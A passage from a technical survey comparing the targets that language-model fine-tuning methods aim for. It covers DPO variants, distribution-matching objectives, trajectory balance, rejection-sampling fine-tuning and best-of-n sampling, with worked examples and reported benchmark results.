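| Policy can express the target | both reach the target | DPO reaches it; two-stage training may not |
| Policy cannot express the target | two-stage training is at least as good | either can win |

In the bottom right cell, the two methods return the same policy if the reward model can express exactly the implicit rewards that the policy can.

One of their proofs uses the same family of policies as Gopalan and colleagues, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0. DPO stays at the uniform reference for every β, because the first two answers push θ equally hard in opposite directions. At β = 0.1, two-stage training ends much closer to the target, at a distance of about 0.69 nats compared with 2.9 for DPO. But it gives one of the two good answers more than 99.9% of the probability, while the target makes them equally likely. A higher J within a limited class of policies therefore does not guarantee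 that the policy keeps the target's variety.

Shi and colleagues argue that language models are more likely to be in the bottom row than in the top right cell, where DPO may seem to have the advantage because it skips the reward model and any errors in it. Their reason is that scoring a finished answer is easier than encoding success rates for every partial one.

They also argue that DPO needs more data even when both models are expressive enough. In a task with two-token answers, the reward of the first token depends on only k of d features. A reward model can use this sparsity to reach a squared error of order k·log(d)/n from n comparisons. DPO's error is of order d/n, because the value of later tokens mixes the reward with the reference model, which removes the sparsity. With d = 1,000 and k = 10, DPO's error is about 14 times larger, ignoring constants. However, the estimator with the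 smaller error has to search over sets of features, which is impractical in general. The proven error bound for the efficient alternative is of order √(k·log(d)/n), which is no better than d/n in the range of n where the lower bound on DPO's error applies.

The experiments used GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model, on a dataset of safety preferences, with another model's score as the true reward. Two-stage training did better when half of the policy's layers were frozen and the reward was kept perfect. DPO, here trained on fresh samples, did better when the reward model was weakened instead. With 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, an explicit reward model also learned preferences better than DPO's implicit reward did. The direction of these results matches the theory, but we can't tell from them which cell of the table applies to a current large model.

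### What the repairs guarantee

AuxDPO, the method that Gopalan and colleagues propose, adds an adjustable offset δ(y) to each answer's implicit reward. The offsets can absorb the part of the reward that the policy cannot express. To stop them from absorbing everything, AuxDPO requires

Σ π_ref(y)·δ(y)·∇log π_ref(y) = 0,

which means that adding δ to the reward would not change the direction in which reward maximization first moves the policy. In the three-answer example, this forces the first two answers to share the same offset. The offset cancels in the difference between their implicit rewards, so the true reward gap between them sets θ, at −1/(2β), and the offsets take care of the third answer.

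For large enough β, AuxDPO's minimizer is guaranteed to be close to the best policy in the class. At β = 10 in the example, AuxDPO gives θ = −0.05 and the best value is about −0.053. At β = 1, it gives −0.5 and the best value is −1.0. The data must also determine the gap between the first and second answers, through comparisons of the two with each other or of both with the third. If the data include only comparisons of the first and third, any θ fits them equally well. Gopalan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on general preference data and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 25% before training, 27% after DPO, 32% after IPO and 39% after AuxDPO. The gain is large, but accuracy does not measure closeness to the best policy in the class.

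Chi-squared preference optimization, or χPO, deals with answers that are rare in the data. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, replace the logarithm in the DPO loss with

φ(z) = z + log z, where z = π_θ(y)/π_ref(y),

and limit how large the implicit reward gap can get. This corresponds to adding a χ² penalty, which grows with the average of z under the policy, to the KL penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the new optimum multiplies an answer's probability by at most about 1 + R/β, whereas the tilted target can multiply it by up to exp(R/β). Equally rewarded answers keep their relative probabilities under both, but χPO's optimum fails the slope test.

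Their example has four answers. The reference gives a₀ half of the probability, a₁ and a₂ 5% each, and a₃ the rest. The learner knows that a₀ has a reward of 0.5, that a₃ has 0, and that one of a₁ and a₂ has 1 and the other 0. In truth a₁ is the good one. With ten comparisons, neither a₁ nor a₂ appears about 12% of the time, and the learner has to guess. If it guesses wrong and β = 0.1, the results are:

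| Policy | Probability of a₀ | Probability of a₂ | True expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 5% | 0.30 |
| DPO | 6% | 94% | 0.03 |
| χPO | 72% | 26% | 0.36 |

DPO lowers the probability of every answer in the data, which is another case of likelihood displacement. Two-stage training with the same wrong reward would end at the same policy, so this is a weakness of the KL penalty rather than of DPO in particular.

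Huang and colleagues prove that, for a suitable β, χPO achieves nearly as much expected reward as any policy that the reference covers well, with an error that shrinks like 1/√n. This requires a policy class that contains the new optimum. χPO gets this guarantee by giving up the tilted target, so a model trained this way should not match π* even if training succeeds completely. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) gives the same kind of guarantee for policies represented as tables of probabilities. Its method trains several policies on separate parts of the data and favours answers on which they agree.

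Running DPO on fresh samples, with new preference labels as the policy changes, keeps the original target. Shi and colleagues show why it can help. For pairs drawn from the current policy, the gradient of J equals the gradient of

−(1/(4β))·E[ ( true reward gap − implicit reward gap )² ],

if one ignores the effect of θ on the sampling. Maximizing J therefore also fits reward gaps, but with a squared error and on the policy's own answers, while ordinary DPO uses a logistic error on whichever pairs are in the data. The logistic loss gives little weight to pairs whose implicit gap is already large. A scheme called PILAF compensates by drawing such pairs more often, which makes the DPO gradient approximately proportional to the gradient of J.

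The approximation is good only when rewards span a small range and the implicit reward is already accurate. If rewards span a range of 1 and every implicit reward gap is within 0.1 of the true gap, the relative error in a pair's weight is at most about 5%. If rewards span 5 and the gaps are off by up to 1, the bound is 39 times the weight, which is too large to be useful. In the GPT-2 experiments, the advantage of two-stage training over DPO on fresh samples grew as the reward scale rose from 0.4 to 4. Shi and colleagues also prove that fresh samples do not always close the performance gap when the policy class does not contain the target policy. For example, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0, DPO with PILAF sampling stays at the uniform reference policy.

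## Methods that fit the target distribution directly

DPO approaches the tilted target through a model of how people choose between answers. If a program can score any text, a more direct method is distribution matching, which writes down the target distribution and fits the policy to it instead of starting from a reward to maximize. For most distribution matching methods, the tilted or the filtered distribution exactly minimizes the loss, but the methods behave differently when training doesn't reach that minimum.

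### The distributional policy gradient

Let P(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β), which equals Z·π*(y). Computing P(y) for a given text takes one pass through the reference model and one call to the reward function. Drawing samples from π* is the hard part, and ordinary supervised training would need them. Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman (2019), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models*, avoid it with importance sampling, which draws from another distribution q, the proposal, and reweights the draws. The loss is the forward KL,

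KL(π*‖π_θ) = Σ π*(y)·log π*(y) − Σ π*(y)·log π_θ(y),

and only the second sum depends on θ. Hence

−∇KL(π*‖π_θ) = Σ π*(y)·∇log π_θ(y) = (1/Z)·E_q[ ( P(y)/q(y) )·∇log π_θ(y) ].

Training raises the log-probability of each sample, weighted by the ratio of its probability under the target to its probability under the proposal. If the network can express π*, then π* minimizes the loss. Otherwise, the minimizer is the expressible policy that gives samples from the target the highest average log-probability.

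The factor 1/Z only changes the step size when there is a single prompt, but Z(x) varies across prompts, so leaving out 1/Z(x) changes how much each one counts. For the filtered distribution, Z(x) is the reference's success rate, so a prompt the reference gets right 1% of the time would count one fiftieth as much as one it gets right half the time. Averaging P(y)/q(y) over the proposal's samples gives an estimate of Z(x).

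When Parshakova and colleagues sampled from the changing policy, training had trouble converging. They instead sampled from a fixed distribution q, and replaced q with the policy only when the policy fitted validation data better than q did. On strings of 30 binary digits that had to contain a given pattern, the trained network came extremely close to its target.

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, applied the method to GPT-2 and defined the target with constraints, such as that half of all texts mention a woman. Of all distributions that satisfy this constraint, the one closest to the reference in KL is proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(λ·φ(y)), where φ(y) is 1 for texts that mention a woman and 0 for others. If the reference mentions women in 10% of its texts, λ is log 9. In general, they find λ by reweighting samples from the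 reference until the weighted average of φ matches the value the constraint requires.

Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) write in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* that reward maximization cannot express such a constraint, because a reward scores one text at a time. This is true without a KL penalty, but with β = 1 and a reward of log 9 ≈ 2.2 for every text that mentions a woman, KL-regularized training has the same optimum as distribution matching. More generally, any target P that is positive wherever the reference π_ref is positive is the optimum of KL-regularized training with the reward β·log(P/π_ref). Distribution matching therefore adds no new optima, except for targets that rule out some of the reference's outputs. It does make the choice of target explicit and allow a choice of divergence.

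### A logarithm apart from the gradient of J

Since log P(y) = log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β, the weight on a sampled answer in the gradient of J can take another form:

r(y) − β·log( π_θ(y)/π_ref(y) ) = β·log( P(y)/π_θ(y) ).

When the distributional policy gradient samples from the policy itself, its weight is P(y)/π_θ(y). This update differs from the KL-regularized RL update only by a logarithm and a constant.

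| | Policy gradient of J | Distributional policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on a sampled answer | β·log(P/π_θ) | P/π_θ |
| Average weight, used as a baseline | changes with the policy | always Z |
| Weight at the target, less the baseline | 0 | 0 |
| Divergence that the update reduces | KL(π_θ‖π*) | KL(π*‖π_θ) |

Korbak and colleagues show that the right-hand column is not reward maximization, although it resembles it with P/π_θ as the reward. The ratio depends on θ, so a true gradient of its average would need an extra term. That term would cancel the whole update, because the average of P/π_θ is the same constant, Z, for every policy.

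The missing logarithm matters most for answers to which the policy gives far too little probability. Suppose the target gives an answer 10% of the probability, the policy gives it 0.1%, and the policy's other answers are in the right proportions. If the policy is a table of probabilities, exact gradient descent on the forward KL raises that answer's parameter at a rate of 0.1 − 0.001 = 0.099, compared with about 0.005 for the reverse KL. As the policy's probability for the answer goes to zero, the forward KL rate approaches 0.1 and the reverse KL rate approaches zero. This is why people describe the forward KL as "mass-covering" and the reverse KL as "mode-seeking", although both have the same minimizer here.

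Those rates assume exact gradients, but in practice the gradients are estimated from samples. The neglected answer is 100 times as likely under the target as under the policy. The policy produces it once in a thousand samples on average, so 61% of batches of 500 do not contain it. Weights are even more uneven for long texts, because a text's weight is a product over its tokens. If the log-weight is a sum of 1,000 independent terms, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, then 22,000 weighted samples carry about as much information as one sample drawn from the target.

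Training toward a rare target is hard to start for the same reason. In one task, Korbak and colleagues trained a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 to include the word "amazing", which initially appeared in one in 10,000 of its texts. At that rate, fewer than one in five batches of 2,048 texts include the word. Khalifa and colleagues had dealt with this by replacing the proposal with the current policy whenever the policy came closer to the target in forward KL, so that useful samples became more common during training. Korbak and colleagues added the baseline Z, which makes the weights shrink to zero as the policy reaches the target. Without the baseline, every sample would still have a weight of Z at that point, and the updates would stay noisy. In batches of 256, training with the baseline brought the word into half of the texts after a million samples, while training without it never reached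 that rate.

### Other divergences

Forward and reverse KL both belong to the f-divergences, which have the form

D_f(π_θ‖π*) = Σ π*(y)·f( π_θ(y)/π*(y) )

for a convex function f with f(1) = 0. Differentiating gives Σ f′(π_θ/π*)·∇π_θ, so gradient descent puts a weight of −f′(π_θ(y)/π*(y)) on each answer sampled from the policy. Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, built a general method, f-DPG, that can use any of these divergences with any target whose score one can compute.

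Here w is the ratio π*(y)/π_θ(y), and each weight is shifted so that it is zero when w = 1. The table gives the weight on an answer with zero probability under the target (w = 0) and on one whose target probability is 100 times its probability under the policy (w = 100).

| Divergence | Weight | Ruled out, w = 0 | Neglected, w = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | log w | −∞ | 4.6 |
| Jensen–Shannon | ½·log((1 + w)/2) | −0.35 | 1.96 |
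| Squared Hellinger | 2·(√w − 1) | −2 | 18 |
| Forward KL | w − 1 | −1 | 99 |

Three of these, all but the reverse KL, can take the filtered distribution as their target. They differ in how strongly they favour producing neglected answers over avoiding wrong ones.

If the network can express the target, the target is the exact minimizer of all four divergences. Yet Go and colleagues found that the choice of divergence changed the balance between alignment and diversity. In their experiments, no divergence was best in every case, but Jensen–Shannon often beat the forward KL by a wide margin. The differences persisted in larger models. Their runs must therefore have had a representation gap, an optimization gap or both.

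Dymetman isolates the representation gap with three-token texts that are correct when the first and last tokens match. The policy conditions only on the previous token, so it cannot check whether the last token matches the first. The policy of this kind with the lowest forward KL to the filtered distribution is correct only 39% of the time, compared with 35% for the reference. Maximizing J at a very small β gives a policy that is almost always correct but produces the same text more than 99% of the time. Neither policy is close to the target, whose texts are varied and always correct, and no amount of training would make a policy of this kind match it.

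### Precision and coverage in theorem proving

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, use the filtered distribution as the target for reasoning models. Their method, α-DPG, has a parameter α that moves the divergence from the forward KL (α near 0) to the reverse KL (α near 1). The weight on a sampled answer is

( w^(1−α) − 1 )/(1 − α),

where w is now the ratio of the filtered distribution to the policy. In training they drop the constant 1/(1 − α) and cap the rest at 10, because small values of α are unstable without a cap. The cap does not move the minimizer, since every correct answer has w = 1 there.

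As α approaches 1, the method approaches plain reward maximization. At α = 0.999, w^(1−α) is 1.005 for a correct answer whose probability under the policy is a hundred times too low, 1 for a well-represented correct answer, and 0 for a wrong answer, so the method barely favors the underrepresented answer over the well-represented one.

A theorem in the same paper splits the divergence into two parts. For a policy with accuracy p,

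D_α = (1 − p^α)/( α(1 − α) ) + p^α·D_α(correct part of the policy‖filtered distribution).

The first part penalizes wrong answers, and the second compares only the correct ones. Suppose α = 0.999, accuracy is 70%, and the reference gives ten correct answers equal probability. Concentrating all the probability of correct answers on one of them adds about 1.6 to the divergence, while raising accuracy by one percentage point reduces it by about 10. At α = 0, by contrast, the penalty for wrong answers is only −log p, or 0.36, while giving any correct answer zero probability makes the divergence infinite.

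Kruszewski and colleagues tested this on Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. They trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek prover on about 10,000 problems and evaluated it on 200 others, with 256 attempts at each. The last column of the table is the entropy of the lemmas the proofs cite, so higher values mean more varied proofs.

| Training | Right on one attempt (pass@1) | Solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) | Lemma entropy |
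|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 86.5% | 4.14 |
| GRPO, β = 0 | 70.0% | 81.0% | 2.60 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% | 3.94 |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8% | 88.0% | 3.90 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% | 3.87 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% | 3.47 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 2.54 |

Raising α increases precision and reduces coverage fairly smoothly, as the theory predicts. The best α-DPG model solved only three more of the 200 problems than GRPO with a strong KL penalty, and only two more than a method that optimizes pass@k directly.

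The results in the table do not establish Kruszewski and colleagues' conclusion that the loss of diversity in reinforcement learning comes from the reverse KL and not from the target. The GRPO run that lost diversity had no KL penalty, so it was not minimizing a reverse KL to any tilted target. The run with β = 0.1, whose tilted target is close to the filtered distribution on most problems, ended up much like α-DPG with α = 0. The results fit the simpler explanation that leaving out the penalty caused the loss.

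No run came near its target either. The filtered distribution is always right, while the α = 0 model was right 62% of the time, which alone puts it about half a nat away in forward KL on a typical problem. To find out why the divergences lead to different models, Kruszewski and colleagues suggest training with a small α first and then raising it, though they have not yet run that experiment. If the final model keeps more diversity than one trained at the high α throughout, the path of training is responsible. If not, the limits of the network are responsible.

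Estimating Z(x) from four answers per problem worked about as well as estimating it from 128, probably because an error in Z multiplies all of a problem's ratios by the same factor. After the baseline is subtracted, this changes only the step size for that problem, unless a ratio reaches the cap. But if the four answers used for the estimate are also the ones being weighted, their ratios add up to at most four, so a single correct proof among them can never get a ratio of 100, however low its probability under the policy.

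### Squared-error methods

At the tilted target, log π_θ(y) − log π_ref(y) − r(y)/β has the same value, −log Z, for every output. A network can therefore learn the target by regression. Let

Δ(y) = log π_θ(y) − log π_ref(y) − r(y)/β + log Z_ψ,

where Z_ψ is a learned estimate of Z, and minimize ½·E_q[Δ(y)²] over both θ and Z_ψ. If q gives every output some probability, the loss is zero only when π_θ = π* and Z_ψ = Z. The samples can come from any such q without importance weights. If the network cannot express π*, the minimizer depends on q, much as DPO's depends on which pairs are in the data.

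Two research communities arrived at this loss separately. Trust-PCL, a control algorithm from 2018, rests on path consistency, the fact that under the optimal policy the total reward of a path, less β times its log-ratio to the reference, is the same for every path from a given start. Relative trajectory balance, from 2024, came out of work on generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which learn to build objects step by step with probabilities proportional to a given score. Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Trajectory Balance is equivalent to Trust-PCL*, prove that the two losses are identical up to a factor of β². The proof is short. Multiplying Δ by −β gives

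r(y) − β·log( π_θ(y)/π_ref(y) ) − β·log Z_ψ,

which is Trust-PCL's error term if β·log Z_ψ is the value of the starting point.

This expression is also the weight in the gradient of J, with β·log Z_ψ as the baseline. Deleu and colleagues show that the gradient of the squared error is proportional to the policy gradient of J when the samples come from the current policy and the effect of θ on the sampling is ignored. With such samples, trajectory balance therefore reduces the reverse KL as KL-regularized reinforcement learning does, and an error in Z_ψ adds noise to the gradient without biasing it.

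The paper that introduced relative trajectory balance had reported that, on a toy problem with 25 clusters of points, the new loss recovered the target but KL-regularized reinforcement learning missed some clusters. Deleu and colleagues traced the failure to a mix-up over the word "reward". What GFlowNet researchers call the reward is the exponential of what reinforcement learning researchers call the reward, so the earlier comparison had exponentiated twice. For example, two clusters with intended weights of 10 and 1 would be weighted about 8,100 to 1. With the right reward, reinforcement learning recovered all the clusters about as accurately as relative trajectory balance. Deleu and colleagues also gave both methods the same exploratory samples, so the corrected reward may not account for the whole improvement.

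The squared error offers something new when the samples come from a distribution q other than the policy. In the earlier example with two outputs and β = 0.001, a million steps of exact gradient ascent on J brought the log-odds to only 14.5, while the target is 1,000. If q keeps producing both outputs equally often and Z_ψ stays at its best value, each step of size 1 on the squared error halves the remaining distance, and ten steps bring the log-odds to 999. Part of the difference is scale, since the squared error uses r/β instead of r, but even a thousand times as many steps on J would only bring the log-odds to about 21. The worse output's contribution to the squared error's gradient does not vanish as its probability under the policy falls, because q still produces it.

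For text, no practical q covers every output, so an error in the learned Z can hide an error in the policy. Suppose the policy gives every output in the data exactly 1% of its target probability and puts the rest of its probability on texts that q never produces. If Z_ψ is 100 times too large, Δ is zero on all the data and the loss is at its minimum. With the true Z, every Δ would be −4.6 and the error would be obvious. When there are many prompts, a network has to predict Z(x) for each one. With a binary reward, this amounts to predicting how often the reference would get that question right.

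### FlowRL and DMPO

FlowRL applies the GFlowNet approach to reasoning models. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li et al., 2026) describes it as learning a partition function for a target that grows exponentially with reward, and notes that it still minimizes the reverse KL. The exact minimizer is the target that FlowRL's score defines, which is the tilted target only if the score includes π_ref.

Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization (DMPO) avoids learning Z by comparing two distributions over only the group of answers that GRPO samples for a prompt. One is proportional to exp(r/τ), where τ is a temperature, and the other to exp(φ), where φ is an answer's average log-probability per token. DMPO adds the squared difference between the two, multiplied by a constant, to the GRPO loss.

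Li and colleagues state that a policy that drives this extra term to zero samples answers in proportion to exp(r/τ). That would be true if φ were the log-probability of the whole answer. Because φ is an average, a perfect match in every group requires

log π(y) = |y|·( r(y)/τ + c ),

where |y| is the answer's length in tokens and c is a constant for the prompt. Between two answers of 400 tokens, with τ = 1, a reward difference of 0.1 then changes the odds by a factor of e⁴⁰. The exact minimizer is thus far more concentrated on the best answers than the stated one. The reference is also absent from it, so equally good answers of equal length end up equally likely, whichever the reference preferred. DMPO's minimizer fails both tests for the tilted target. Li and colleagues report that DMPO had lower entropy than GRPO during training, which they read as confidence, but which is also what this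 minimizer would lead one to expect.

It did well as a training method. The main tests were hard combinatorial problems, such as finding short tours. The score is the quality of the model's solution relative to a heuristic solver's, and invalid solutions score zero. The last column is average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Problems given as images | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
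| GRPO | 38.4% | 42.5% |
| FlowRL | 38.9% | 40.2% |
| DMPO | 43.1% | 44.5% |

Training with the matching term alone scored 38.5% on the image problems, practically the same as GRPO. The gain came from combining the two losses, and the combined loss has no simple target distribution. Solution quality and accuracy also don't measure how many different good answers a model still gives, so we can't tell from these scores whether DMPO prevented collapse or only trained a better solver.

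## Rejection-sampling fine-tuning and best-of-n

Distribution matching uses importance weights because developers cannot sample directly from its target. When a verifier only accepts or rejects answers, samples from the target are easy to get. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a developer draws answers from the model, discards the ones that fail, and trains the model on the rest by maximum likelihood. The method involves no β and no partition function, so the filter alone determines what the model is trained toward.

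### The procedure and its history

*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes two early versions of rejection-sampling fine-tuning. STaR (2022) generates one answer per question by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, and restarts training from the original pretrained model each round. RAFT (2023) samples several answers per prompt, keeps those with the highest reward, and continues training the current model. ReST (2023) belongs to the same family.

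The method is still in use. *DeepSeek-R1* describes using it between two stages of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek collected about 600,000 correct reasoning samples for this step, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025). In *WHALE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) use an online version to train small Qwen3.5 agents on search questions, mathematics and chess puzzles. Each agent makes eight attempts at each task, trains on the accepted ones, and then generates the next batch with the updated weights.

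RAFT compares well with more elaborate methods on accuracy. Xiong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that averaged 23.6% on three mathematics benchmarks before training. RAFT raised the average to 52.3%, PPO to 52.5% and GRPO to 56.3%. RAFT with PPO's probability ratios and clipping reached 56.1%.

### What one round targets

With unlimited samples, the training loss for a prompt is the average of −log π_θ(y) over the filtered distribution, which is the reference conditioned on a correct answer. This loss equals KL(filtered‖π_θ) plus a constant, so the filtered distribution is its only minimizer. GX-Chen and colleagues likewise interpret STaR and RAFT as a forward-KL fit to a distribution that the filter approximates. An ideal round therefore produces the limit of the tilted target as β goes to 0, which doesn't match the target at any positive β.

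To aim at a positive β, the developer has to accept some wrong answers. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) gives the textbook rule of accepting an answer with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is an upper bound on the reward. The accepted answers are then exact samples from the tilted target. In the example where the reference is right 10% of the time and β = 0.228, the rule keeps every correct answer and one in every 81 wrong answers. With graded rewards and a small β the rule becomes useless, because at β = 0.001 an answer 0.1 below r_max is accepted with probability e^−100.

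Mixing unfiltered samples into the data can also match the tilted target for a single question. If the question starts at 10% accuracy, eight filtered answers to every unfiltered one give (8 + 0.1)/9 = 90%, the same as the target at β = 0.228. But the same mixture would bring a question that starts at 1% up to 89%, while the tilted target at that β is 45%.

### Repeated rounds

Under a binary reward, a second ideal round changes nothing, since the filtered distribution contains no wrong answers to remove. Real rounds are not ideal, and the result depends heavily on how thoroughly each one fits its data. If each round takes only one small gradient step on fresh samples, correct answers get a weight of 1 and wrong ones a weight of 0, so the average update is the ordinary policy gradient of expected reward. For a tabular policy, this update widens the gap between a likelier correct answer and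 a rarer one, whereas fitting the data fully in each round would preserve their ratio.

Full fitting has its own problem when samples are few, because it can permanently eliminate correct answers. If a table of answer probabilities is fitted exactly to four accepted answers, a correct answer that holds 20% of the total probability on correct answers will be missing from the data 41% of the time. The table then gives it zero probability, so it is never sampled again. Restarting each round of training from the original weights, as STaR does, would not bring it back, because the latest model still generates the training data.

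Xiong and colleagues found that RAFT improved faster than GRPO early in training but its entropy fell quickly, and they attribute GRPO's later lead to this loss of exploration. Entropy should fall somewhat even if RAFT is approaching the filtered distribution, because wrong answers disappear, so their curves don't show whether RAFT also distorted the proportions among correct answers.

With graded rewards, each further round changes the target distribution. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, study a loop in which someone draws K outputs from the current model, picks one with probability proportional to exp(r), and trains the next model on the picks. In the limit of large K, each round multiplies every output's probability by exp(r) and renormalizes, so after t rounds the model is the tilted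 target with β = 1/t. As t grows, the model approaches the starting model restricted to outputs with the maximum reward, provided those outputs had positive probability at the start. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) finds the same limit when individual curators' preferences do not fluctuate.

A finite K weakens each round, because no output's probability can grow by more than a factor of K. In the 10% example, one round raises accuracy to 23% with very large K and to 14% with K = 2. With several reward levels, a finite K also makes the weights no longer exponential in the reward, so the result is not on the tilted path.

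Ferbach and colleagues also analyse loops that add samples from a fixed reference in every round. They prove that expected exp(r) rises above its starting value, but such a loop does not end at the top reward level. For large K, setting the next model equal to the current one gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) / ( c − exp(r(y)) )

for some constant c. This is the optimum under a forward-KL penalty, with exp(r) as the reward. Adding reference data to each round therefore regularizes the model, but toward a different family of distributions than the reverse-KL penalty does.

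### What shifts the target in practice

Developers rarely train on the accepted samples unchanged. Removing duplicates flattens the distribution, because each distinct answer is kept once no matter how often it was drawn. With 100 draws, an answer with a probability of 8% almost always appears and one with 2% appears 87% of the time, so the ratio of their expected counts falls from 4:1 to about 1.15:1. The effect depends on what counts as a duplicate. Removing only exact copies changes little for long solutions, which almost never match word for word.

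Capping the number of samples per question preserves the proportions among correct answers if the developer chooses at random which ones to keep. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), a project on weather-reporting agents, keeps at most two correct runs per question and prefers those with fewer execution errors, then fewer turns, then shorter responses. Suppose a model's correct answers are equally likely to be short or long, eight sampled answers pass the filter, and the developer keeps the two shortest. Long answers then make up only 2% of the training data. Dividing each answer's loss by its length, as Xiong and colleagues do in their improved RAFT, also shifts training toward shorter answers. A model that fit the data completely with those weights would give each correct answer a probability proportional to its reference probability divided by its length.

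Rejection sampling also gives easy prompts more weight. As *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) points out, drawing the same number of samples for every prompt yields more accepted samples for easy prompts. Leaving out 1/Z(x) causes the same imbalance in distribution matching. The imbalance does not change the optimum for a network that can fit every prompt separately, but a network with limited capacity will fit the easy prompts better. Capping the number of accepted samples per prompt reduces the imbalance. The recipe in *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) probably increases it, because it draws four candidates per query and favours queries on which the candidates agree.

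Hard prompts may drop out of the training data altogether. With four draws, a question with a 10% success rate yields no correct answer 66% of the time, and one with a 1% success rate yields none 96% of the time. The data then contain no information about the target for that question. STaR puts the correct answer in the prompt and asks the model for reasoning that leads to it, but such reasoning follows a different distribution from reasoning that succeeds unaided. For software agents, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, also train on failed runs, using a second model to exclude the erroneous steps from the loss. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, this raised the share of issues resolved by 3.7%, compared with 2.4% for discarding failed runs. The data no longer come from the filtered distribution, because they include runs that the verifier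 rejected.

The network may fit even ideal data imperfectly. *ThinkSafe* (2026) measures the error by KL(filtered‖π_θ) and considers filtering the fitted model's outputs again. Kruszewski and colleagues proved a decomposition that, at α = 0, splits this error into two terms. The first is −log a, where a is the probability that an output of the fitted model passes the filter, and the second is the divergence that remains among correct answers. Filtering again removes the first term, which is 0.22 nats for a model that is right 80% of the time. It leaves the second, so distortions among the correct answers stay in the data and carry into the next round.

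### Best-of-n as a distribution

Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the reference and returns the one with the highest reward. It involves no training, but it defines a distribution that one can compare with π*. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive it for rewards without ties. If F(y) is the chance that a reference sample scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the chance that it scores strictly lower, then

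π_n(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ.

With a binary reward and random choice among correct samples, best-of-n returns a wrong answer only if all n draws are wrong. Correct answers keep their relative probabilities, and so do wrong ones, so the resulting distribution belongs exactly to the tilted family. In the 10% example, n = 22 gives an accuracy of 1 − 0.9²² ≈ 90% at about 1.76 nats from the reference, which is almost exactly the target for β = 0.228. The same n corresponds to other values of β on other questions. If the initial success rate is 1%, accuracy rises only to 20%, which corresponds to β ≈ 0.31. If it is 50%, the corresponding β is about 0.07.

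For continuous rewards, let u be the share of reference samples that score below a given answer. Under the reference, u is uniform between 0 and 1. The largest of n such values has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so

KL(π_n‖π_ref) = E[ log n + (n − 1)·log u ] = log n − (n − 1)/n,

because log u averages −1/n under that density. Many papers have used this formula for language models in general. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is only an upper bound when outputs have appreciable probability. With two equally likely outputs, the true value never exceeds log 2 while the formula grows without limit. In the 10% example at n = 22, the formula gives 2.14 nats instead of 1.76. Published curves that rely on it therefore make best-of-n look more costly in KL than it is.

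The derivation also shows how best-of-n differs from the tilted target. Its log-ratio to the reference is log n + (n − 1)·log u, which depends on rank alone, while the target's log-ratio is linear in the reward itself. The two coincide only if the reward is a linear function of log u. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove the equivalent condition that the reward has a maximum b and that, below it,

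P( reward ≤ l ) = exp( (l − b)/(β(n − 1)) ).

For other reward distributions, the nearest tilted target is the one with the same expected reward. The distances KL(π_n‖π*) to that target, in nats, are as follows:

| Reward under the reference | n = 4 | n = 22 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential tail below a maximum | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform | 0.019 | 0.001 | under 0.000001 |
| Normal | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.66 |

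When rewards are normally distributed, the distance between the best-of-n distribution and the tilted target grows with n. This is because rewards under the tilted target have the same spread as under the reference model, while the reward of the best of n draws varies less as n increases.

The mismatch can also be large when there are few outputs. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) uses three outputs with probabilities of 75%, 20% and 5% and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-10 changes the probabilities to 6%, 54% and 40%, while the tilted target with the same expected reward has 36%, 17% and 47%. The distance between these two distributions is about 0.47 nats. Best-of-10 gives most of the probability to the middle output because it ranks second, even though its reward is only slightly higher than the worst output's.

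The paper proposes a variant, soft best-of-n, that picks one of the n samples with probability proportional to exp(r/β), much like the curators in Ferbach and colleagues' loop. The KL distance from its output distribution to the tilted target shrinks in proportion to 1/n. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) draws a random number of samples instead of a fixed one, which gets close to the optimal trade-off between reward and KL.

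### Near-optimal reward and long outputs

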